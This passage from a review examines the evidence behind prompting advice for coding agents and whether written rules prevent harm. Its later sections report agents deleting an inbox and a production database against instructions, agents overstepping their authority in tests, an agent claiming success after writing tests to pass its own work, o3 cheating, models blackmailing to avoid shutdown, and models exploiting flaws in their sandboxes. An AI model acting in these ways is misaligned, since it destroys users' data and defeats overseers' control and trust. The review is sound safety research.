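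(1 − π)α ÷ [π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α]

The expression in square brackets is the share of all tests that come out positive. The table uses α = 5 per cent and β = 20 per cent.

| Tips that researchers choose | Really work | Tests with a positive result | Positive results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly doubtful | 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| Mostly promising | 50% | 42.5% | 6% |

The tests are equally rigorous in both rows, but someone counting the positive results would conclude that one tip in eight works in the first row and more than two in five in the second.

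A fair audit of the advice is feasible, at least for tips with larger effects. Detecting a rise in success from 60 to 70 per cent takes about 180 tasks, each run with and without the tip, so testing 100 randomly chosen tips would take about 36,000 runs. That is fewer than the 60,000 runs Bjarnason and colleagues used just to measure how much scores vary. The estimated share of tips that work would still have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the audit would miss most tips that help by only a few points. Some advice would be hard to test at all, as Voria and colleagues found when they had to discard more than half of the instructions they extracted from context files.

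### Verdicts on thirteen common tips

In the table below, "supported" means the tip produced the promised benefit in most of the set-ups tested in controlled comparisons, and "supported under conditions" means it did so only for some models or tasks. "No detectable effect" means the comparisons showed no consistent benefit, though there may be a small one. "Contradicted" means the tip made results worse. "Untested" means no controlled study described so far has isolated the tip, even if there is good evidence that the problem it is supposed to solve exists.

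| Advice | Verdict | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Give the full, exact requirements at the start | Supported | The largest study used simulated conversations, not coding agents |
| Correct outdated lines in context files | Supported | Prevents wasted steps, but agents usually fixed the bug anyway |
| Add "think step by step" | Supported under conditions | Helped older models; adds little to models with built-in reasoning |
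| Use a skill chosen by someone who knows the work | Supported under conditions | Large gains on specialised tasks; public software skills did little |
| Divide the work among several agents | Supported under conditions | Can help when the parts are independent; often hurts otherwise |
| Assign an expert role to get more accurate answers | No detectable effect | Changes style more clearly; some tests found losses |
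| Be polite, be rude, offer money or make threats | No detectable effect | Large swings on single questions mostly cancel out |
| Have the agent draft a context file | No detectable effect | Raised running costs by 20 per cent or more in the main study |
| Keep the context file short so that the agent obeys it | No detectable effect | The test used one very simple rule |
| Have the agent write its own skills before it starts | Contradicted | Success fell with all three agents tested |
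| Record facts that the agent can't find in the project | Untested | A few encouraging cases |
| Have the agent write tests before the code | Untested | No comparison of the order with equal budgets |
| Start a fresh session when a long one goes wrong | Untested | Long conversations do cause problems |

The number of tips in each category depends on how you divide them. Splitting politeness, rudeness, money and threats into four rows would raise the number of tips with no detectable effect from four to seven. What the supported tips have in common is more informative than these counts. Exact requirements, corrected lines and well-chosen skills all give the agent information it would otherwise lack or get wrong.

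### An audit of 193 practices

Jarmak's August 2026 review is the nearest thing to a systematic audit. It draws on 164 scholarly works, 100 practitioner records, 29 benchmark records and 17 records from systems that Jarmak runs. It covers how to test coding agents, limit their access, supply them with information and review their work. It leaves out research on prompt design except where that bears directly on reliability, so it can't settle most arguments about how to phrase prompts.

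Jarmak started with 244 candidate practices and admitted 193 after rejecting, splitting and removing some. A practice could qualify with one scholarly source or two independent practitioner accounts, so admission shows that it has a traceable basis, not that it works. Jarmak labels 29 entries as having too little evidence to support a recommendation.

Of Jarmak's four groups of evidence, the closing chapter counts only the strong one, for four of the review's six parts.

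| Part of the review | Strong items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring agents and designing experiments | 18 of 32 | 56% |
| Limiting damage and recovering from failures | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Supplying information: search, context limits and memory | 20 of 42 | 48% |
| Dividing work among agents and controlling cost | 8 of 29 | 28% |

Of the 133 items in these parts, 49 (37 per cent) are strong, and the other 84 are directional, corroborating, or null or conflicting. The 37 per cent is not the share of advice that works, because one practice can have several items and a strong item may support only one step of a practice. The part with the highest share of strong items is about how to test agents, so its evidence is little help to someone who wants to know how to steer them.

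The practices with the most serious consequences did not have better evidence. Jarmak ranked 52 practices by urgency and found a correlation of −0.004 between a practice's rank and whether it had any strong evidence. The most consequential practice was to limit what an agent can damage, and the only incident evidence for it was two practitioner reports. Jarmak recommends it anyway because anyone can check the mechanism directly. For example, if the same credentials can change both the live data and the backups, you can issue separate credentials and confirm that a forbidden write fails. This is a good argument for a control you can verify with one attempt, but it doesn't extend to advice about wording, whose effect may take hundreds of runs to detect.

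The grades are uncertain, since Jarmak lowered six of the twelve that were rechecked. Most of the twelve relied on a single synthesis graded as strong and were especially likely to have inflated grades, so the recheck doesn't show that half the catalogue's grades are too high. Jarmak did all the final grading alone and published a random sample of 20 practices with the grades hidden so that others could check the grading, but the August edition includes no completed outside review. It also lacks searches of three major databases, the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Scopus.

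### Counting papers about prompts

In 2025, Do, Dinh and colleagues presented a meta-analysis, *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It covers some of the prompting research that Jarmak left out. They surveyed more than 150 papers and company blog posts. They identified 21 properties of a prompt, such as clear objectives, examples and politeness, and counted the papers that supported each property for six kinds of task.

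No paper supported 56 of the 126 combinations of property and task. Clear and direct wording had no supporting paper for any kind of task, even though it is standard advice in vendors' guides. Perhaps it seems too obvious to test. The properties with the most support were giving examples, breaking a hard task into steps, and providing the right amount of relevant information.

The count covers only papers that support a property, so it can't show how often a tip works. A reader would also need to know how many papers looked for a benefit and found none. Politeness, for example, has at least one supporting paper for every kind of task, yet the larger tests of tone found no consistent benefit.

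Do and colleagues then ran their own experiment on four sets of questions, covering general knowledge, common sense, science and school mathematics. They added a popular tip to a prompt that already asked the model to answer step by step. The table shows the range of changes across the four sets, in percentage points.

| Addition to the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
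| "Please" | +3.0 to +7.5 | −9.5 to +2.5 | −3.5 to −1.0 |
| An offer of $100 for every correct step | −1.0 to +4.5 | −10.5 to −5.0 | −3.0 to 0 |
| An instruction to verify each step | −4.0 to +5.5 | +1.5 to +7.0 | −3.5 to −0.5 |

All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per set, so many of the individual changes could be chance. Qwen's four losses after the offer of money, however, are too large and consistent to dismiss easily. Telling the model to verify its steps raised all four of Qwen's scores but lowered all four of o3-mini's.

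Combining tips could lower scores further. On the common-sense questions, o3-mini scored 88.5 per cent with the basic prompt, 87.0 per cent with "please" added and 82.0 per cent with an instruction to reflect on what it already knew. With both additions, it scored 71.0 per cent. People who paste a whole list of tips into a prompt are probably using a combination that nobody has tested.

The study also shows how training can change the effect of a phrase. Do and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen on the same 2,500 examples, but added "please" to every instruction for one of them. Using "please" in the test prompt raised that copy's average score from 71.5 to 78.0 per cent, and the other copy's from 72.4 to 75.1 per cent. They trained only one copy each way, so the exact difference is uncertain. Still, a vendor could make a phrase more or less effective by changing the model's training data,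 and users couldn't tell.

### Earlier beliefs about programming

Programmers relied on experience more than research long before they had agents. Devanbu and colleagues asked Microsoft developers to rate their agreement with 16 claims about software from 1 to 5. The developers agreed most strongly that code reviews improve quality (4.48) and were most divided on whether the choice of programming language affects the number of defects. They said their beliefs came mainly from personal experience and much less from research.

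Experience also led developers on two projects to disagree about whether teams spread across several locations produce worse code. When Devanbu and colleagues examined the records, they found very little effect on quality in either project.

Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, checked ten beliefs about where bugs occur against the histories of 37 open-source projects. For each release, they measured how strongly a feature of a file, such as the number of people who had changed it, correlated with the bugs that developers fixed in it over the next six months. Overall, the data strongly supported only two beliefs. One was that files are more prone to bugs when their main contributors wrote fewer of the lines, which 30 per cent of surveyed practitioners believed. The most popular belief, held by 76 per cent, was that files with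 a complicated change history tend to have bugs, and the data supported it less strongly. *Assessing Developer Beliefs* (2019) likewise found that practitioners' beliefs did not match the data from 46 projects.

Shrikanth and Menzies used a strict test, counting any correlation below 0.4 as no support, so some of the beliefs that failed may describe a real but modest tendency. More usefully, they found that a belief could have support in one release of a project but not in another, and that support weakened more often than it strengthened as a project matured. A developer may therefore have learned something true on one project and applied it to another where it didn't hold. Similarly, "think step by step" worked on GPT-3, and people kept recommending it after vendors had trained models to reason without it.

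Some older beliefs about software engineering have also done poorly when tested. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues, 2020) checked five widely cited beliefs against records from 1,356 developers who had completed the same ten exercises in training courses between 1995 and 2006. The records clearly supported only one belief, that attention to quality also makes developers more productive. The exercises typically took an afternoon and 100 to 200 lines of code, so the results are weak evidence about large projects.

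Shrikanth and colleagues also cite a review by Fucci and colleagues that found no evidence of an advantage from writing tests before code. Many developers now tell agents to write tests first. This could still help an agent, but the finding on human programmers is a reason to check whether it does before making it a standing rule.

The researchers chose well-known beliefs that their data could address, so support for two beliefs out of ten and one out of five doesn't show that about a fifth of programmers' beliefs are right. A count of published tests of agent advice has the same problem.

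Better evidence alone may not change practice. *Views on Quality Requirements in Academia and Practice* (2020) describes earlier research that found a contradiction between developers' stated wish for evidence and what they would accept as evidence. *A Preliminary Search for Evidence on Government Software Engineering Practices* (2026) reports that government software staff see the lack of evidence as a possible barrier to adopting better practices and rely heavily on grey literature when making decisions. The researchers have begun trying out a checklist for judging such sources, which may be more realistic than expecting busy teams to read research papers.

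### The case for trusting practitioners

Experienced users have good reason to doubt that a benchmark can test their advice. Passing tests don't show whether code is easy to maintain, follows the team's conventions or reads the way its owner would like. Context files contain a lot of guidance on such matters. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found implementation details in 69.9 per cent of the files it analysed and descriptions of architecture in 67.7 per cent, but security requirements in only 14.5 per cent. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* found that agents whose code worked still broke about a third of the applicable project policies.

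That is a strong objection to judging a context file only by task success. But researchers can measure these other outcomes too, and the results so far are mixed. Agents broke only slightly fewer policies when they had a consolidated list, and in the ETH Zurich study, overviews did not help them find the right code. The objection therefore supports writing down conventions much more than it supports writing overviews.

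Users' own tests cover some of what benchmarks leave out. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports a survey in which 73.5 per cent of respondents said they try models on tasks from their own work, and 49.0 per cent said they check tone, style or personality. Only 38.8 per cent said they run the same prompt again to check that the result is stable. These users were judging models, but anyone who judges a tip the same way tests it on a realistic task with little protection against chance differences between runs.

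Averages can also hide cases where a tip matters a lot. The skill for the Viper library clearly helped, although the average public skill did not, and Kim and colleagues found both large gains and large losses from teams of agents. Someone who works on one kind of task every day may well have found a tip that helps only with that kind of task.

Such a tip is hard to tell from a useless one, because useless tips also seem to help in some set-ups by chance. A practitioner can make a stronger case by predicting where a tip will help and testing the prediction on new tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* does this for teams of agents, and its predictive model picked the best arrangement in 87 per cent of cases held back for testing. The study presents its threshold for when extra agents stop helping as a practical rule, not a universal principle. That caution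 is sensible, since the similar 45 per cent rule failed in both of the customer service cases where it predicted a benefit.

Practitioners can also argue that their skill is judgement that can't be reduced to rules. A good user may notice early that an agent has misunderstood the task, or know which of its claims to check. Close observation can also reveal things that scores don't show. Jarmak set up a test of subagents with about 200 trials and found from the records that the main agent had never started a subagent. Anyone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that subagents don't help.

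Little direct evidence exists on this kind of skill with agents, and research on programming is mixed on whether experience helps. Shrikanth and colleagues cite one study in which the first few years of experience were associated with better performance, and a later one in which years of experience predicted performance poorly. In their own data, experience neither made developers faster nor reduced defects. But years spent programming may be a poor measure of skill with agents.

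An experiment could give experienced and new users the same agent and tasks, and give a random half of the new users the experienced users' written advice. If the experienced users did better and the advice closed the gap, their skill could be written down. If the gap remained, new users would have good reason to learn by watching them work but less reason to copy their context files, so claiming that experienced users have skills they can't write down is a poor defence of their written tips.

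Finally, practitioners can say that studies come out too late. Most tests of prompt phrasing used models that vendors have since replaced, and people using a new model soon have experience with it that no paper covers. This is a good reason not to apply old results mechanically, especially since Do and colleagues found that the same sentence can improve one model's performance and worsen another's.

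Tips also go out of date, and this is harder to notice because a study normally names the models it tested, while most rules in context files don't even come with a reason. The delay is also getting shorter in some areas, since Xu and Wu tested outdated context files on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in 2026. Rerunning an existing test on a new model takes much less work than designing a test, so researchers could update the best-known results after each major release. Shrikanth and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers and practitioners routinely retest old beliefs about programming.

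## Can a written instruction serve as a safety measure?

Some rules people write for agents are meant to prevent harm, such as rules against deleting data, publishing a package, spending money or contacting anyone without approval. In *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, Yan (2026) collected 481 CLAUDE.md files from public projects and used a language model to pick out 870 security rules, such as "Never commit secrets or tokens".

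Agents usually follow a clear rule that applies to the task, but that may not be enough when a mistake is permanent. Suppose an agent follows a rule 95 per cent of the time and has 100 chances to break it. The developer should expect it to break the rule about five times. If the rule is about code comments, the developer can fix the mistakes in a few minutes. But if the rule is to ask before deleting customer records, even one unapproved deletion could ruin the business.

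### How small failure rates add up

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p each time it has the chance, and each occasion is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n occasions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 actions is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

| Failure rate per action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
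|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Only actions that could break the rule count. An agent may make 100 tool calls and have just one opportunity to delete anything important.

Real failures also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent loses track of a rule in 1 per cent of sessions, and then breaks it at all 100 opportunities in each of them. The average failure rate per action is still 1 per cent, but the chance of any failure in a given session is 1 per cent, not the 63 per cent it would be if failures were independent. Each bad session is much worse, though, and a team that runs 100 sessions still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

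Experience is a poor way to show that a failure rate is low enough. After n trials with no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). Thirty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 10 per cent, though they would convince many people. Keeping the risk of any failure over 100 actions at 1 per cent requires a rate of about 0.01 per cent, and showing that takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

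A vendor can observe enough runs to measure very low failure rates. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in under 0.01 per cent of its responses. Even so low a rate could matter at scale, because at 0.01 per cent there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one case in 10,000 responses.

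### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. The details come from Yue's posts on X. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had performed well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from the real one. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that she called it a "rookie mistake".

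According to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page, Yue's explanation is that the agent lost the instruction during compaction, in which a harness replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits within the model's limit. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* presents this explanation as Yue's belief, so it is plausible but not established.

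If Yue is right, the model was no longer receiving the instruction when it deleted the messages. The weeks of testing couldn't have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small for the conversation to need compaction. More tests on that inbox would have increased her confidence without making the real task any safer.

The agent could do this damage because it had permission to delete mail. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough. The instructions to stop that she sent from her phone also failed, and she stopped the agent by shutting down the program.

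### The PocketOS database

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. There are two first-hand accounts. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the customer's side. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, gives the side of Railway, which hosted the database.

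According to Crane, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, working in a staging environment, a copy of the service for testing. It ran into a problem with a credential and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the live data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane says safety rules were in force in both Cursor's system prompt and the project's own rules. The specific wording comes from the agent's answer when Crane asked it to explain itself, in which it quoted a rule never to guess and a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Crane considers these quotations consistent with the rules the agent had, while Gizmodo says only that the agent had "apparently" received those rules.

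The answer Crane calls a confession is text the model generated after the event, and it may not reflect what caused the action. The rule about git, a tool for managing versions of code, didn't literally cover a request to a hosting company. Most people would see that deleting a database is worse than the actions the rule named, but an agent may not make that connection. Nobody can list every dangerous action in advance.

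The two accounts agree on the permissions that mattered. PocketOS had created the token to manage its domain names, but the token gave access to everything in its Railway account. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit a token to certain operations. Abdelwahab says that narrower types of token existed, but admits that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make clear which to choose. Railway's website delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its interface for programs, which the agent used, carried them out immediately.

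At first PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old backup, because Railway had stored the newer ones with the data they were meant to protect. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps separate backups for disasters, and that it later recovered all the customer's data. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs. The delay protects customers whether or not an agent has read any rules. As Jarmak argues about a similar database incident, the possible damage depends on what the agent can do, and a warning in the prompt does not reduce that.

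These incidents show how much damage a single failure to follow an instruction can cause when no other safeguard is in place. We can't use them to estimate how often instructions fail, because people rarely post about an agent that asked for approval and waited.

### A preregistered test of a rules file

Dhuri tried to measure what a rules file adds at the points where an agent could do harm. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code in advance and compared the rules file with a neutral file of about the same length. Codex CLI lost about a third of its score on the hidden tests because it followed a rule that conflicted with the task. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

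The main planned outcome was the number of certain kinds of bug in the agents' code. The automatic checkers flagged 31 places, but all were false alarms. Because even the runs without the file had no real bugs, the test could not show a benefit.

More worryingly, Codex CLI often reported success when it had broken the requested behaviour. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task as complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests passed because it had written them for the extra requirement. A developer who read only the final message would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

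For the safety part, three of the agents worked on projects with one of four kinds of boundary that they were not supposed to cross. The rules file contained one extra rule about that boundary. For three of the four kinds, a filter with no model in it, called a gate, blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Behind the gate, the agents made forbidden attempts in three of the 45 steps without the rules file and two of the 45 with it. All five of those steps were by OpenCode with a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked every attempt.

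This provides almost no evidence on whether the file reduced attempts. The rarer a failure is, the more runs it takes to show that an instruction prevents it. By the sample size formula given earlier, it would take about 630 runs in each group to distinguish an attempt rate of 7 per cent from one of 3.5 per cent.

Because of a scripting error, the study also has no result for its main safety comparison at those three kinds of boundary. Dhuri had planned to run the agents without the gate as well, both with and without the rules file, but the script always turned the gate on for those two groups. The fourth kind of boundary never had a gate, and no agent crossed it in 15 runs without the rules file or 15 with it, too few runs to show a difference. Agents with the neutral file had no gate at any boundary, and they crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs.

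One result suggests that the file may have helped. OpenCode carried out one kind of unauthorised action in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it, although the gate blocked one further attempt. But this was one of many secondary measures, and five runs are too few to rely on. The file had no visible benefit on another measure, as agents asked for confirmation before a destructive action in 8 of 15 runs with the file and 11 of 15 without it.

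### When nobody states the limit

Users often don't state the limits of a task. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, tested whether agents infer those limits. They developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority if it posts there from the user's account.

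The study tested four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort, over 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one with GLM 5.3. Agents overstepped about as often when they completed the task, in 19.1 per cent of those runs.

Zhang and colleagues overgeneralise when they conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. They built the tasks from known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent astray, so the rate for ordinary tasks could be much lower. *SNARE* (2026) reports an almost identical rate of 19.51 per cent for coding agents, but its scenarios were also designed to bring out this behaviour, so the match is probably a coincidence.

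The study did not test whether a written prohibition helps. Its designers made sure that nothing the agent could read named the forbidden action or warned against it. They varied other things instead:

- More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort).
- Agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action would cause direct harm (17.9 and 20.8 per cent, p = 0.12).
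- Ordinary pressures, such as a vague request, led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the agent's material (23.5 against 17.6 per cent, p = 0.002).

Agents could also consult a simulated user, who refused any forbidden action they proposed. They consulted the user before finishing in 31.8 per cent of runs, and overstepped in 14.0 per cent of those runs, compared with 21.6 per cent of the others. Asking may well have prevented some mistakes, but the agents chose when to ask, so the runs in which they asked may have differed in other ways. A stronger test would instruct the agent to ask in a random half of the runs.

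### What changes when the limit is written down

Telling an agent clearly what it is allowed to do can greatly reduce out-of-scope actions. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests that left room for a damaging mistake. In one, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish but also the only copy of a service's credentials. One version of the prompt included a paragraph on what the agent was allowed to do. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 0.0 per cent of runs with that paragraph and 17.1 per cent without it. In a larger test with several harnesses, removing the paragraph raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for each model they could compare.

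This is the best evidence that written limits work, but a test with no failures doesn't rule out risk. The reported figures are consistent with a comparison of 76 scenarios, and an agent with a true failure rate of about 4 per cent could still pass all 76. The paragraph also described the same boundary that the test checked. Qu and colleagues see this as a flaw in safety tests, because an agent can follow the text without working out the boundary for itself. That is good enough for a user who can foresee the danger, but in the PocketOS case the quoted rules did not mention the action that caused the damage.

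*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) gives some idea of how often explicit prohibitions fail under pressure. It tested agents whose memory still contained information that someone had withdrawn. Even when the prompt prohibited the unsafe action, agents chose it in 12.9 per cent of trials. Most of these failures came from one scenario about deleting backups, in which the rule allowed an exception with written approval. In the other four scenarios that had a rule, the failure rate was 4.6 per cent. At that rate, an agent making 20 independent decisions would have a 61 per cent chance of failing at least once.

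Agents chose the unsafe action in 81.0 per cent of trials without a rule. But those trials used different scenarios from the trials with a rule, so the difference between the two rates doesn't measure the rule's effect.

The wording of a rule matters for some models. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) compared rules that used words such as "must", "should" and "recommend". GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 almost always complied whatever the wording, but compliance by Grok and DeepSeek fell sharply when the rule was weaker than a command. Compliance also fell sharply when the prompt cited a manager's authorisation or a board policy on costs. A false claim of authority in a file or web page that the agent reads could have the same effect.

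Researchers also tested whether explicit prohibitions would stop models from 2025 from misbehaving. METR reported that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on programming tasks and that telling it to solve them in the intended way made little difference. Anthropic tested models in invented scenarios where they could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Instructions against blackmail made it less common but did not eliminate it.

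Newer models do better on some of these tests. Anthropic says it has completely removed the blackmail behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, training has improved, but this doesn't show that prohibitions have become more reliable. Anthropic has since described other cases of models acting against their users' instructions, including one agent that altered records and another that hid a code change.

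*Reckless Agentic Behavior* compares destructive actions more directly. In one set of Claude Code tests, testers wrote the beginning of the model's response. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 per cent of cases, and the older Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48 per cent. These tests were meant to provoke failures, so the improvement is more informative than the rates themselves.

### Instructions that undermine safety rules

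A safety rule is rarely the only instruction an agent receives. Users also tell it to finish the job, and many recommended workflows include an instruction to keep going until the tests pass. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compared runs with and without this kind of pressure to persist. In the runs with it, the harness instructed the agent to complete the task and prompted it again whenever it stopped.

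In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke a rule only in the persistent version. Half of these violations happened before the harness sent any further prompts, when the agent had only the original instruction to finish. When the harness instead sent a marker with no instruction to continue, violations did not differ significantly from those in runs without persistence in 23 of 24 comparisons. The wording therefore seems to cause much of the effect. Persistent agents also did far more work per run, which gave them more chances to break a rule.

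Another instruction can partly offset this pressure. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) tested agents working alone in a persistent harness, where they broke rules in 51.4 per cent of runs. Telling them to keep notes on what they were doing and why lowered this to 35.4 per cent. A simulated user who questioned the agent's decisions worked better, lowering it to 25.0 per cent.

The average combines very different results for different models. The commercial model's violation rate fell to 2.1 per cent with the notes, as low as with the questioning user. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, stayed at 54.2 per cent, even though it wrote the notes in all 48 runs.

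Telling an agent to be careful can also stop it from doing useful work. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents analytical tasks in which they should complete some stages but stop at others because a requirement was missing. With an added instruction that it could stop when justified, GPT-6 Astra stopped correctly in 79 per cent of cases, up from 23 per cent, but continued correctly in 67 per cent, down from 82. Reporting only the first result would overstate the instruction's benefit.

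### What to write and what to enforce

Instructions are easy to write, they reduce harmful actions in many tests, and they can cover matters that permission settings can't express. Yan compared the security rules in CLAUDE.md files with Claude Code's built-in controls and found a matching control for only about 4 to 16 per cent of the rules, depending on how closely the control had to fit. For example, a setting can block the command in "Never run npm publish", but no control matches "Never put customer secrets in logs", because applying that rule requires judging what counts as a secret.

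The share of rules that are impossible to enforce may be lower than 84 per cent, because Yan excluded controls that require extra code, such as hooks and most secret scanners, and the method found only about two thirds of the rules it was meant to find. But a developer who writes a rule gets no sign of whether anything enforces it. Enforced and unenforced rules look the same in the file, so it is easy to mistake an unenforced rule for a safeguard.

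Some rules can be turned into automatic checks. Dhuri cites a system called ContextCov, which generates checks from context files. Agents complied with 88.3 per cent of the rules when they had the checks, and 67.0 per cent when the same rules were only in the prompt. The checks clearly improved compliance, but it is still too low for irreversible actions. For those, it is safer to remove the permission or make the action reversible.

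| Risk | What to tell the agent | What to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting live data | Work on the test copy, and ask if the fix seems to need live data | No credentials for live data, delayed deletion, and backups out of the agent's reach |
| Publishing a package | Prepare the release and leave publishing to a person | No publishing credentials, and a block on the command |
| Mishandling email | Which messages matter and why | Permission to read mail and save suggestions, but not to send or delete |
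| Overspending | What is worth buying | A spending limit on the account |
| Putting secrets in logs | What counts as a secret | A scanner, which will catch only the kinds it recognises |

A harness can also require the agent to wait for approval. In the tests by Qu and colleagues, agents in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs, compared with 5.4 to 27.7 per cent in three more permissive harnesses. But OpenHands had no such advantage in the study by Zhang and colleagues, where all three harnesses had rates between 18.1 and 19.7 per cent. The benefit may therefore depend on how the harness is set up. An agent that waits for approval may also get less done, and people can tire of approving requests, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo.

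The two layers are more useful together. If the instructions leave a 1 per cent chance of a forbidden attempt per action, and the enforced limit independently stops 99 per cent of attempts, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. The instructions still matter because they reduce the number of attempts that could get through a gap in the limit. They also save the agent time it would waste on blocked actions.

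Enforced limits can fail as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects when a model tries to escape a testing environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Anthropic also reports that models made use of several mistakes in how it had set up these environments, though without compromising any outside system. Railway says narrower tokens were available, but PocketOS still ended up with one that could delete everything. Trying a forbidden action once on something disposable can show whether a limit works, and the test is worth repeating whenever the permissions change.

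## Where do safety evaluations depend on prompting know-how?

How strict an agent's limits need to be depends partly on what the model can do, such as whether it could break into a company's network or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers and government institutes test this with capability evaluations, in which a model attempts dangerous or closely related tasks under controlled conditions. Evaluators use prompting and tooling to bring out what the model can do. This is called elicitation, and it relies on much of the same know-how as steering a coding agent.

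As with GPT-3 in 2020, success on a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, harness or budget. A poor prompt can therefore make a dangerous model look safe in a capability evaluation, whereas in ordinary work it wastes a developer's time or money.

### How evaluators choose prompts and tools

METR (2024) published guidelines that begin with basic elicitation. At a minimum, the model should be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks that exceed its context limit. The evaluator then reads the failed runs and sorts the failures into three kinds:

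- *Spurious failures* have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, the harness cut off part of the instructions, or the model refused on ethical grounds. The evaluator fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the run as a success.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, as when a model misunderstands a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to reduce them on a set of practice tasks but doesn't correct any that remain in the final test.
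- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. The evaluator may correct these in the final test or only on the practice tasks.

This sorting can change the result a lot. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs and the evaluator counts 20 of the failures as spurious, the score could rise to 60 per cent. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that misclassified failures can push the estimate in either direction. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and openly called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only", so its advice was folk knowledge too.

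The separate practice tasks keep luck from inflating the score. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on the same 20 tasks, and each prompt has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding on any task. The highest-scoring prompt will average 67 per cent on those tasks but 50 per cent on new ones. Overestimating a model is safer than underestimating it if the question is whether it is dangerous, but it still distorts comparisons with an older model that the evaluator tested with only one prompt.

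The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced a checklist in July 2025. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". The checklist requires a suitable baseline and a pilot study, and researchers share both negative and positive results. AISI treats the more intuitive parts as norms that are still developing. It also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

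Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals lowered the model's scores on several biology tests. Anthropic therefore reported scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards. That version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the final model's, which may also have lowered its scores.

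The results also depended on the people using the model. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, but a third gave it 0, the lowest score. The experts may have worked on different scenarios or applied the scale differently, though differences in prompting could also explain part of the gap. Anthropic's science fellows found they needed subject knowledge to ask questions that brought out useful information.

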